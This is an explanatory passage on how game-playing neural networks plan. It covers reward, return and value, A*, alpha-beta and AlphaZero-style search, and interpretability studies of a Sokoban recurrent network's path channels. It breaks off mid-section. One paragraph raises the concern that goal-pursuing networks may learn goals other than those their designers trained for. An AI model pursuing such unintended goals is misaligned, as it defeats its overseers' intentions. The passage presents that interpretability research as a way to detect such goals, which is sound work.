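# What learned planners search for: value estimates, heuristics and reward inside game-playing networks

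## Reward, return, value and planning

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, from the environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with good results become more likely. Most agents today are neural networks, which use large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a picture of a board into an output such as a move.

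Some of these networks learn to plan. They represent moves several steps ahead and use them to choose the current move, although nobody wrote a planning procedure into them. The two that researchers have studied most closely are a network for the puzzle game Sokoban and the chess network Leela Chess Zero. Reward shaped the Sokoban network's weights, but this does not imply that the network plans in order to get reward. Explaining why requires distinguishing several quantities that people conflate in ordinary speech.

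### Reward, return and value

A reward concerns a single step. Over a whole game what counts is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually discounted:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Here R_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number no greater than 1, sets how much short-term rewards count relative to long-term ones (Greydanus and Olah, 2019, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*). The Sokoban researchers chose γ = 0.97, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 74 per cent of its undiscounted value, and one a hundred steps away for about 5 per cent.

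The policy is the agent's way of acting: for each situation it gives a probability to every possible action. Once the policy is fixed, each situation has a value, which is the return that the agent can expect on average if it goes on following that policy. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, write this as

v^π(h_t) = E[G_t | h_t]

where π is the policy, h_t is everything the agent has observed up to step t, and E stands for the average over possible futures. The value function is the rule that assigns these values. It depends on the player as well as the board: a winning position is worth less in the hands of someone who often blunders. A close relative, the Q-function, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state, which makes it easier to compare actions.

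Nobody can compute the value function of a large game exactly, because there are too many possible futures to average over, so researchers train a network to predict it. The output that makes this prediction is called the critic, or value head, and the number it produces is a value estimate. The estimate can be wrong, but it is available before the agent acts, whereas the reward arrives only after the step and the return is complete only when the game is over.

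### Sokoban and a worked example

In Sokoban, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. It can push only one box at a time, into a free square, and can never pull. A box in a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the failure becomes apparent. The general game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory.

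Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and a playable area of eight squares by eight. Its rewards come from Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Random moves almost never solve a level, so an agent rewarded only for solving one would have very little to learn from. Weber and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards during the level and gave a reason for each.

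| Event | Reward | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Each step | −0.1 | Encourages the agent to finish quickly |
| Box pushed onto a target | +1 | Encourages progress on single boxes |
| Box pushed off a target | −1 | Stops the agent from collecting +1 repeatedly with the same box |
| Level solved | +10 | Makes the solution worth far more than partial progress |

In an example level, three boxes already stand on their targets, and the rest of the puzzle lies in one row of six squares: agent, floor, box, floor, floor, target. The agent solves it by moving right four times. The first move brings it next to the box, and the other three push the box onto the target. The reward for the last move is −0.1 + 1 + 10 = 10.9. The −0.1 is the cost of every step, the +1 is for pushing the box onto its target, and the +10 for solving the level comes in the final step, according to the documentation catalogued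 by Ecosyste.ms.

| Step | Move | Reward | Return from this step on |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Walk up to the box | −0.1 | 9.66 |
| 2 | First push | −0.1 | 10.06 |
| 3 | Second push | −0.1 | 10.47 |
| 4 | Push onto the target | +10.9 | 10.90 |

The return of the whole solution is −0.1 − 0.1 × 0.97 − 0.1 × 0.97² + 10.9 × 0.97³, or about 9.66. Two steps before the end, just before the second push, the return still to come is −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.9 = 10.47. This is also the position's value if the policy is certain to make both pushes. Suppose instead that one time in ten the agent first steps back, returns, and only then finishes. The detour turns two remaining steps into four and lowers the return to 9.66, so the value of the same position under this policy is 0.9 × 10.47 + 0.1 × 9.66, or about 10.39.

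Reward and value can also change differently. In the table, the reward stays at −0.1 for three steps while the return to come rises. In another level, a bad push might lodge the last box in a corner. That push earns −0.1, the same as a good one, but from then on the agent receives only step costs, and an endless run of −0.1 at this discount sums to about −3.3. The immediate reward is the same for both pushes, but a good value estimate is lower after the bad one.

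Each extra step also lowers the agent's return, both by adding a penalty of 0.1 and by delaying the final reward of 10.9, which is then discounted more. Discounting has the larger effect here. This matters when comparing the published agents, because Guez and colleagues give the step penalty as 0.01. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for a separately trained agent of the same design. With that penalty, the four-step solution would return 10.00, and a longer one would still return less.

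### How training adjusts the network

The Sokoban agents learned by actor-critic training, using one network with two outputs. The policy head (the actor) assigns each move a probability, and the value head (the critic) predicts the return.

1. The network receives the current board. The agent draws a move at random according to the policy head's probabilities, while the critic gives its estimate for the position.
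2. The environment carries out the move and issues a reward. Play goes on for a stretch of steps; Taufeeque and colleagues used 20 steps in each of 256 games running side by side.
3. The training algorithm adds up the discounted rewards of the stretch. If the game is not over, it adds the critic's discounted estimate for the position where the stretch broke off. The total, g_t, stands in for the return.
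4. The algorithm subtracts the critic's earlier estimate from g_t. A positive gap means that play went better than the critic predicted.
5. The gap adjusts both heads, together with the layers beneath them. After a positive gap the move becomes more likely, after a negative one less likely, and in either case the critic's estimate shifts toward g_t.

The policy's weights θ change in proportion to (g_t − v_θ(h_t)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t). The first factor, the gap between the return and the critic's estimate, sets the size and sign of the step. The second is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action a_t more probable. Guez and colleagues describe the critic as a baseline. Subtracting its estimate makes the updates less noisy, because an action then gets credit only for the difference between the actual return and the estimate.

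In the corridor, suppose a half-trained critic estimates the value of the position two steps before the end at 9.0 and the value of the next position at 10.5. The agent pushes and receives −0.1. Using just this one step, the estimated return is −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.5 = 10.09, about 1.09 above the critic's estimate of 9.0. The push becomes more likely and the 9.0 estimate rises, although the only reward in the calculation was a penalty. The large reward comes one step later and moves the 10.5 estimate toward 10.9. Over many games, that correction spreads back to earlier positions.

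Taufeeque and colleagues updated the network with V-trace, an algorithm that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) devised in *IMPALA* for training on many machines at once. V-trace compensates for learning from games played by a slightly older version of the network. After about two billion training steps, the agent solved 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 per cent of a medium-difficulty set.

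The network does not need to receive the reward as an input in this cycle. The training algorithm uses the reward at step 3, and this affects the network only by changing its weights. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues takes in an image of ten by ten pixels, one per square, whose colours mark walls, floor, boxes, targets and the agent. Other designs do feed in something like reward. The agent of Weber and colleagues contains a separate model that predicts future boards and the rewards that come with them, and passes both to the policy. When the researchers removed the reward predictions, the agent learned more slowly, but after three billion steps it solved nearly 80 per cent of levels, close to its performance with the predictions.

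A network that does not receive reward as an input may still represent it, because every reward in Sokoban follows from the board and the move. Training the critic also encourages the shared layers to carry information about the return. But the policy and value heads are separate outputs, and the critic's estimate does not feed into the policy head, so deleting the value head after training would not change how the agent plays. Any value estimate that guides its planning must therefore be deeper in the network.

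### Built-in search and emergent planning

For most of the history of game-playing programs, engineers wrote the planning procedure. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a trained network with a hand-written search that uses the exact rules of the game. Its successor MuZero learns a model of the rules but keeps the hand-written search. Bush and colleagues order such systems by how much of the planning process people supply. The agents given the least learn the whole search procedure but still run it on an explicit model of the environment.

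The code of a hand-written search shows how it compares its options. Weber and colleagues built one such planner as a control. For each first move, it imagined a continuation, summed the discounted rewards its model predicted, and added the estimated value of the final position. It then gave higher probabilities to moves with higher totals.

The Sokoban agent has no such line. Its training was model-free, meaning that the designers gave it neither a component for predicting the next board nor a procedure for trying out moves. Guez and colleagues introduced the design, a recurrent network (one that carries an internal memory from step to step) made of standard parts. It nevertheless solved 99 per cent of test levels after a billion training steps. In the same comparison, Weber and colleagues' agent, which has imagination built in, solved 84 per cent. The recurrent network also solved about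 5 per cent more of the medium levels when the experimenters gave it extra time to compute by making it stand still for a few steps at the start.

Whether this counts as planning at first depended on the definition. Many textbooks reserve the word for explicit deliberation with a model. Guez and colleagues took a behaviourist view and judged the agent by effects such as the use of extra time, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same effects. Bush and colleagues set a stricter test, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They found that the network's activations encode where it will later push the boxes, and they changed its behaviour by editing those activations. On this evidence, the Sokoban agent is an emergent planner, meaning a network that plans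 internally although no search procedure was built into it.

Of the three conditions, evaluation has the weakest evidence. Bush and colleagues observed the network dropping routes that would not work, which shows that something separates good plans from bad ones but does not identify it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each candidate plan and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose among several plans by predicted value. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found a mechanism through which competing routes suppress one another. They compared the activations that determine which route wins to a value function, with reservations.

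Interest in this detail comes from a broader worry that AI networks that pursue goals by internal reasoning may have learned goals other than the ones their designers trained them on. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) presents the Sokoban agent as a first step toward detecting such networks and understanding their goals.

Good play does not show what a planner is aiming for. Suppose the last box can reach its target by two lines, where a line is a sequence of future actions that a planner considers. One takes four steps and returns 9.66, and the other takes six and returns 8.89. A planner that compares accurate value estimates picks the shorter line. So does a planner that estimates no return and follows a heuristic, such as preferring fewer squares, and so does one that tracks the reward itself. Only the last would change its choice if it discovered that the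 environment had stopped rewarding solved levels. The three are indistinguishable from outside on ordinary levels, which leaves open what planning that arose in training uses to rank lines.

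## What it means for a search to evaluate a line

A search's evaluation criterion is the quantity whose size decides which line it selects. A search also has to propose lines, since no program can examine every possible future of a chess game, and order them so that it examines the promising ones first. Most searches prune too, dropping some lines before examining them fully. Each of these jobs can use its own score, which is easy to mistake for the evaluation criterion because a useful score for any of them will tend to be high for good moves. Hand-written searches are useful for learning the difference because their code shows which score is used for each job.

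### A* and alpha-beta search

A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, looks for the cheapest path from a start to a goal. It keeps a list of unfinished paths, called the frontier, and always extends the one with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of reaching state n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. In Sokoban, g could count the steps taken so far, and h could count the squares between the boxes and their targets. A* proposes new lines by extending a path with every legal action, orders them by f, and prunes a path if it already has a lower-cost one to the same state.

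The search stops when a path that has reached the goal comes to the front of the list. No cost remains to be estimated at the goal, so h is zero there and f equals the true cost of the path. If h never overestimates, no unfinished path can turn out cheaper, and A* returns a cheapest path. Swapping one such h for another can change the order in which A* explores paths, and therefore how long the search takes or which of several equally cheap paths it finds, but A* still selects a path with the lowest true cost.

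A small change to the formula lets h also affect which path the search returns. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, describe two common variants. Weighted A* multiplies h by a number greater than 1, and greedy best-first search uses h alone. The greedy version returns the first complete path it finds, even if another has a much lower g. So a heuristic that only saves time in one program can largely decide the outcome in another.

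Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs for decades, handles games with an opponent. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives a small example in which the player has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. An evaluation function scores the resulting positions. The replies to the first move lead to scores of 3 and 6. The opponent would choose the 3, so the first move is worth 3. One reply to the second move leads to a score of 2. The second move is therefore worth at most 2, less than the first, so the search skips the remaining reply.

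Neither this kind of pruning nor the order in which moves are searched can change the result. If the search had started with the second move, it would have examined all four positions and still arrived at 3. But ordering greatly affects speed. A tree with ten moves at each of six levels has a million final positions, and a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search needs to examine only about a thousand. Programs therefore work hard to guess the best move in advance, for instance by running a shallower search first. According to Plaat, the first move that a strong program tries is the best one at more than 90 per cent of the positions in its tree. An observer who found the ordering score inside such a program could predict most of its choices from it, even though the score is not the evaluation criterion.

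Practical engines also prune in riskier ways. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish, which evaluated a position by a weighted sum of hand-made features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It also skipped some branches on the assumption that passing the turn would be worse than any real move. That assumption usually holds in chess, but when it fails, the engine can discard a line that its own evaluation would have preferred. Such pruning affects which line the engine chooses, although it does not rank the lines that remain.

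### The tree search of AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero has no hand-made evaluation or ordering rules. One network supplies both a policy head and a value head, which here predicts the result of the game. During training the program runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and works its way down a growing tree of possible games. At each position s it takes the move a with the largest value of

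Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

This rule is called PUCT. Q(s,a) is the average score of the earlier simulations that took move a, P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for that move, and N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken it. The sum under the root counts the visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate. The policy head therefore mostly determines which moves the search tries and in what order. It also comes close to pruning moves, because the search may never visit one with a tiny probability.

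When a simulation arrives at a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value, and the search passes a score back to every move on the way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the general form of this backed-up score for MuZero:

G^k = r_{k+1} + γr_{k+2} + … + γ^{l−k−1}r_l + γ^{l−k}v^l

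The line starts at depth k and ends at depth l. The terms in r are the rewards the network predicts along the line, and v^l is its value estimate for the position at the end. Q is the running average of these scores. Board games give no reward before the end, and MuZero does not discount in them, so the formula reduces to v^l.

A search's evaluation of a move depends on whether it averages the estimates below that move or takes the worst case. Suppose one move allows two replies, with estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 for the player, and another allows two replies, both estimated at 0.5. Alpha-beta assumes the worst reply and prefers the second move, 0.5 to 0.3. An average over equal numbers of visits prefers the first, 0.6 to 0.5. With more simulations, the visits shift toward the opponent's better reply, and the average approaches the worst-case value. Silver and colleagues saw an advantage in averaging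 because a network's errors then tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta carries the largest error to the top of the tree.

AlphaZero uses true game results in both training and search. In training, the outcome of each finished game (−1, 0 or +1) is the target for the value head. During search, when a simulation reaches a finished game, the program scores it by the rules and uses that result instead of the network's estimate. AlphaZero therefore depends on estimates in the opening, but near the end of a game it compares lines partly by their actual outcomes. MuZero does not have the rules inside its search, so it uses the network's estimate even for finished games, and real results affect its search only through the weights learned in training.

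One more step separates these scores from the move on the board. AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which need not be the one with the highest Q. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit counts amount to. As simulations accumulate, the shares of visits approach the division y of probability among the moves that maximises

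Σ_a Q(s,a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average score under y. The second penalizes departures from the policy head's probabilities P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The weight λ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows how to calculate the best division directly with Newton's method, without waiting for the visits to settle.

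A small calculation shows how much the penalty can matter. Suppose move A has a Q of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.2, and move B has a Q of 0.50 and a probability of 0.8, with c = 1.25 and both Q values held fixed. After 100 simulations, about 61 have gone to B, and the program plays B. After 800, about 550 have gone to A, and it plays A. The policy head's preference for B outweighs A's higher Q in the short search but not in the long one. AlphaZero therefore chooses moves by a mixture of estimated value and the policy's prior preference, in proportions that depend on thinking time.

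A planner with a good enough policy head can also play well with little evaluation. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still performed well on Atari video games with a single simulation per move, a setting in which the policy head alone chooses the action. They suggest that training had built the benefits of search into the policy.

### Three things called "value"

In discussions of learned planners, "value" can mean the true expected return, the critic's output, or an internal score used to select plans.

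The true expected return exists whether or not the network represents it. The critic's output is a number that anyone running the network can read. An internal score that selects plans is whatever makes the network choose one candidate line over another, and researchers have to find it among the activations. By this definition, the score need not resemble the true expected return or the critic's output.

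AlphaZero's programmers included the critic's estimates in the score used for selection, so those estimates influence the choice of move. The Sokoban network has no such connection and plays the same without its critic's output. Every actor-critic agent has a critic, whether it plans by value, plans by a heuristic or does not plan at all, so the presence of a critic does not show that the planning uses it. The critic's output could even depend on the plan, since a network that has already chosen a route can predict its return from the route's length.

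### Ranking well and estimating badly

A score can also be good for choosing actions even when it is a poor estimate of their value. Aichmüller and colleagues trained a network to predict Q-values in planning puzzles with a reward of −1 per step and no discount, so an accurate Q is minus the number of steps left. They used the network in two ways. A greedy player repeatedly took the action with the highest Q in its current state. A weighted A* search kept a frontier of actions from many states and expanded the one with the highest g + 2Q, where g is minus the number of steps already taken.

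| Puzzle type | Solved by greedy play | Solved by weighted A* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% |

The greedy player compares actions only within one state, so adding the same number to all of that state's Q-values doesn't change its choice. The search compares Q-values from different states, so the same change can ruin the search. Suppose the two actions available in state X have true Q-values of −5 and −7, but the network estimates −9 and −11. In state Y the true values are −8 and −10, and the network estimates −7 and −9. The network ranks the actions correctly in both states, but if X and Y are equally deep in the search, the search will expand Y first, although X is three steps closer to the goal.

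Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons why search did worse than greedy play on puzzles much larger than those in training (up to 833 objects in Spanner, against 28). The first is that the network's scores became inconsistent sooner than its ranking of actions broke down. On the training puzzles, the scores had been consistent enough that the search expanded hardly any unnecessary states. The second is the large number of possible actions, which slows any search. The comparison does not separate the two causes. In Sokoban, the search did better than greedy play. On levels of the training size (ten by ten squares with four boxes), it solved all 1,000, while the greedy player solved 681. After a push that ruins the level, the search can return to another state on its frontier, but a greedy player cannot take the push back.

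If a network plans internally, we need separate evidence that it selects good lines and that it estimates return. The network could still use an internal score to choose its plan even if that score matches the true return poorly.

### One position, three choices

The level below, made up for illustration, has one box (B), one target (T) and the agent (A). A # marks a wall and a dot marks a floor square.

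```
#######
#.A...#
#.B...#
#...#.#
#...#T#
#######
```

The two wall squares beside the target mean that the box has to travel along its present row to the right-hand edge and then come down. A planner that looks two steps ahead might compare three lines:

- The walk: step left, then down, to get behind the box.
- The single push: push the box down one square, then step left.
- The double push: push the box down two squares.

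After the walk, the agent can solve the level in seven more steps. After the single push, the inner wall blocks the box, so the agent has to push it back up, and the solution takes thirteen more steps. The double push leaves the box against the bottom wall, where the agent can never get beneath it to push it up, so the level can no longer be solved.

The rewards and discount are those of the Sokoban network. Every line receives a reward of −0.1 at each of its two steps, so these rewards do not distinguish the lines. The returns below assume the best possible play afterwards. The learned estimate comes from a hypothetical critic that can detect a stuck box but has not learned to account for the inner wall. It values the three final positions at 8.3, 8.6 and −2.0, while their true values are 8.52, 6.54 and −3.33. The backed-up score is −0.1 − 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.97² times the estimate. The distance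 heuristic ignores walls and counts the squares across and down from the box to the target.

| Line | True return (higher is better) | Score from the critic (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walk | **7.82** | 7.61 | 5 |
| Single push | 5.96 | **7.89** | 4 |
| Double push | −3.33 | −2.08 | **3** |

A planner that ranks by the true return walks, one that ranks by this critic pushes once, and one that ranks by distance pushes twice and loses the level. Such clear disagreements are rare in ordinary play because a trained critic is mostly right and shorter distances mostly go with higher returns. An experimenter usually has to look for positions that produce them or build such positions.

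### Telling the criteria apart

Changing the level can distinguish a planner that ranks lines by return from one that ranks them by distance. Removing the two inner wall squares leaves the distances at 5, 4 and 3, but the double push now leads to a solution that takes seven steps in total, with a return of 8.52. The other two lines both take nine steps and return 7.82. A planner that uses an accurate estimate of return therefore switches from the walk to the double push, while one that uses distance chooses the double push on both boards.

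The altered board also allows a test with return held fixed, because the walk and the single push now have equal returns but different distances. If a network keeps choosing the line that leaves the box closer across many such pairs in varied layouts, something other than return is influencing it. One pair would prove little, because any planner has to break ties somehow.

To compare the choice with the critic, the experimenter plays out each line, reads the critic's estimate at the end and calculates the backed-up score. If a network reliably walks on the original board, its choice goes against the critic's scores, so the critic's output cannot be determining the move. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the critic determines the move, because the policy and the critic learned from the same games and share most of their layers, and would usually agree even if neither used the other. The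 informative positions are those where the critic is wrong or prefers a different move from the policy. This comparison is the natural one for Leela Chess Zero, which has a separate value head.

These comparisons concern what the score measures. Editing activations directly can test whether a particular set of them selects the line. If a suspected score does this, raising it for the losing line should make that line win, and an edit of equal size to unrelated activations should not. In AlphaZero, the effect of one such edit follows from the formula. If every Q is set to the same value, the first term no longer favours any move, and the best division of visits exactly matches the policy head's probabilities.

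In a network with emergent planning, the plan and its score may lie in the same activations, which makes it harder to edit one without changing the other. If an experimenter writes a whole route into the network and the agent follows it, this shows that the plan controls the action, but not how the network selects a route without intervention. A more precise intervention is to disable the competition between routes. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in the Sokoban network by setting to zero the weights through which two routes suppress each other, after which both routes stayed active.

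Decoding alone cannot show whether a search evaluates a line. The usual decoding tool is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a network's activations. A probe may succeed by computing the property itself from a copy of the board in those activations. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board and found that these did far worse than probes on the network's activations. This shows that the network has computed the property, but not what the network uses it for. For example, a perfect probe of A*'s memory would recover the heuristic h even in a run where h affected only the speed of the search.

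The problem is worse for value, because a probe for it is almost guaranteed to succeed. Training the critic puts information about the return into the layers it shares with the policy, so a probe that finds this information there may have found only what the critic uses.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how well the directions that predict the Sokoban agent's moves also control them. Over 10,000 moves, they edited the agent's activations to try to make it take a different action. Edits along the directions that probes had found for the agent's own future moves succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time. Edits to the network's path channels, grids of activations that each mark where a box or the agent will move in one direction, succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time. For box movements, the success rates were closer, at 82.5 per cent for the probe directions and 86.3 per cent for the path channels.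 Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes giving weight to any channel that helps the prediction, including channels that merely correlate with the plan.

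## How the Sokoban network forms and selects a plan

The Sokoban network stores its plan in grids of activations whose positions correspond to the squares of the board. Researchers can therefore watch a route extend, reach a wall or be replaced by a competing route, and they can edit it as it forms. Guez and colleagues called the design DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Most of the later research concerns DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move.

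### The DRC(3,3) network

The network is convolutional up to its last stage. Each convolutional layer computes a square's new value from a small patch of squares around it, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. A two-layer encoder processes the picture of the board and passes its output to three ConvLSTM layers, which are convolutional layers with a memory. Each ConvLSTM layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square, for a total of 96 channels.

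One pass through the three layers is a tick. The third layer's output goes back into the first at the next tick, so after three ticks the network has done nine layers of computation in sequence. A small conventional network then takes the last layer's output and produces the outputs of the policy and value heads. The memory lasts from one move to the next, so the network can continue a half-finished route.

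At each tick, a ConvLSTM layer updates its memory c and its output h:

c = f ⊙ c_prev + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

Here c_prev is the memory from the previous tick, ⊙ multiplies two grids square by square, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The gates f, i, j and o are grids that the layer recomputes at each tick from the encoder's output, the preceding layer's output and its own previous output. The j and o gates are important for planning. Values of j lie between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 blocks new activation on that square. Values of o lie between −1 and 1, so this gate can make the output negative.

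Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network depends much more on h than on c. When they replaced c with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by 21 per cent. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels.

The recurrent layers use 3×3 kernels, so a route can grow by only one square per convolution. Long routes therefore take time to compute, which helps explain why this network improved by 4.7 per cent when it received the first board ten times before it had to move. The trained network also gains some time by pacing before it acts. Guez and colleagues saw no improvement from extra time in a simpler recurrent network without convolutions.

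Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent needs more time to plan longer routes. In their levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was fourteen squares long. We would expect this if the plan spreads backward from the far end, square by square, to the entrance. The result does not show that the network compares routes, because any computation that spreads locally would take longer in a longer corridor.

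### Reading and rewriting the plan

Under Bush and colleagues' definition, a planner must form plans, evaluate them and act on them. To find the plans, they trained linear probes on their own DRC(3,3) agent, which had an eighth as much training as Taufeeque and colleagues' network. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen.

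Each probe used only the 32 memory values at a single square of one layer. Adding the values from neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network stores its plan for each square at the same position in its memory. The predictions mostly form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well over the fifteen ticks.

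To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in the other half the path of a box. They drew 25 levels of each type and turned and mirrored them to make 200. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The experimenters changed its memory g at chosen squares by adding the direction w that a probe had learned for a particular answer:

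g′ = g + w

At every step, the researchers wrote "never" along the short route. They also kept an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
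| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly affect behaviour, although the evidence is weaker for boxes in the first layer. Random directions also worked about a third of the time in most conditions, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. Results varied widely between random sets. Without the "never" marks, success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the agent's walking mainly by ruling out squares, and plans pushes more by extending a route.

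Another test used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent could seal by mistake. The agent solved none of them without extra time but most of them with it. Adding a single arrow, such as one that led the agent into the corridor or moved the near box aside, could let the agent solve such levels without extra time. The arrow supplied a piece of the plan that the network would otherwise have needed several more ticks to compute.

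### What the decoded plans show about evaluation

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from pictures of the decoded plan in handmade levels. In one level, the network first plans to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces the first one. In other levels, two boxes start with routes to the same target, and one of them switches to another target. In two of these examples, the box that keeps the target could not have reached any other.

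The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they placed a wall across a planned route, the network found another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched to that route in three examples and kept the longer one in two.

A yes-or-no check for obstacles and conflicts would be enough to produce most of these changes. A planner that kept comparing the expected returns of all available routes would be unlikely to miss the two shortcuts, but a planner that compares returns could miss them if it stopped searching once it had a complete route. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network does treat some routes as complete. They chose the examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the pictures do not show how often it occurs.

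The network plans routes from boxes to targets even on boards with no agent to push the boxes. Bush and colleagues infer that it searches for a feasible way to connect boxes with targets. On some of these boards, the finished plan later faded, and the researchers could not explain why.

Du and Chung (2026) provide an indirect check of Bush and colleagues' findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but withheld the findings. The teams rediscovered 75.8 per cent of 11 findings on average. One of the 11 was that the network evaluates a plan and revises it when the route is infeasible or inferior.

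Du and Chung don't score the finding on evaluation separately, but report an average of 63.9 per cent for the four findings about how plans form. The teams never recovered one of the four, the search from both ends, so the automated grader must have accepted the finding on evaluation in more than half of its gradings to produce that average. This is modest support, since Chung also co-wrote the original paper and the AI models may have seen it in training. It also doesn't settle which criterion the network uses to evaluate plans, because a team could meet the requirement by showing that plans improve, without identifying what the network compares.

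### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues found the path channels by manually inspecting all 96 channels. If a box-right channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. A route that takes a box two squares down and then two squares right appears as two active squares in the box-down channels, followed by two in the box-right channels.

| Group | Channels | What it marks | Success of edits |
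|---|---:|---|---:|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will move in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Movement in two or more directions | |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, on every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | |
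| No label | 21 | No clear pattern | |

The last column shows how often edits changed the agent's move as intended. Editing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are weak evidence about planning, because these channels only pass on a move that the rest of the network has already chosen. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they control the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves that pushed one.

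The network turns a box's route into a move in several stages. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so an agent-down channel copies the box-down route, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels also build the agent's path to the box. The grid-next-action channels then pick out the direction marked on the agent's square, and the pooled channels spread it across the board, where the output stage can read it.

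Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the path channels, which are the 59 box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels, store the plan between moves. At each move they set the stored values of these channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. This reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. The network therefore relies on what the path channels carry over from earlier moves.

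Short-term path channels mark moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term path channels mark moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will later go down. The short-term right channel pushes the j gate of the short-term down channel toward 0 on that square, while a long-term channel stores the later push. Once the first box has passed, the gate opens, and the stored push moves into the short-term down channel.

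### How a route grows

The network starts a route from both the box and the target. The encoder's kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels on a few squares beside them. This activation extends from a box in the direction of a push, and from a target backward along the direction from which a box could arrive.

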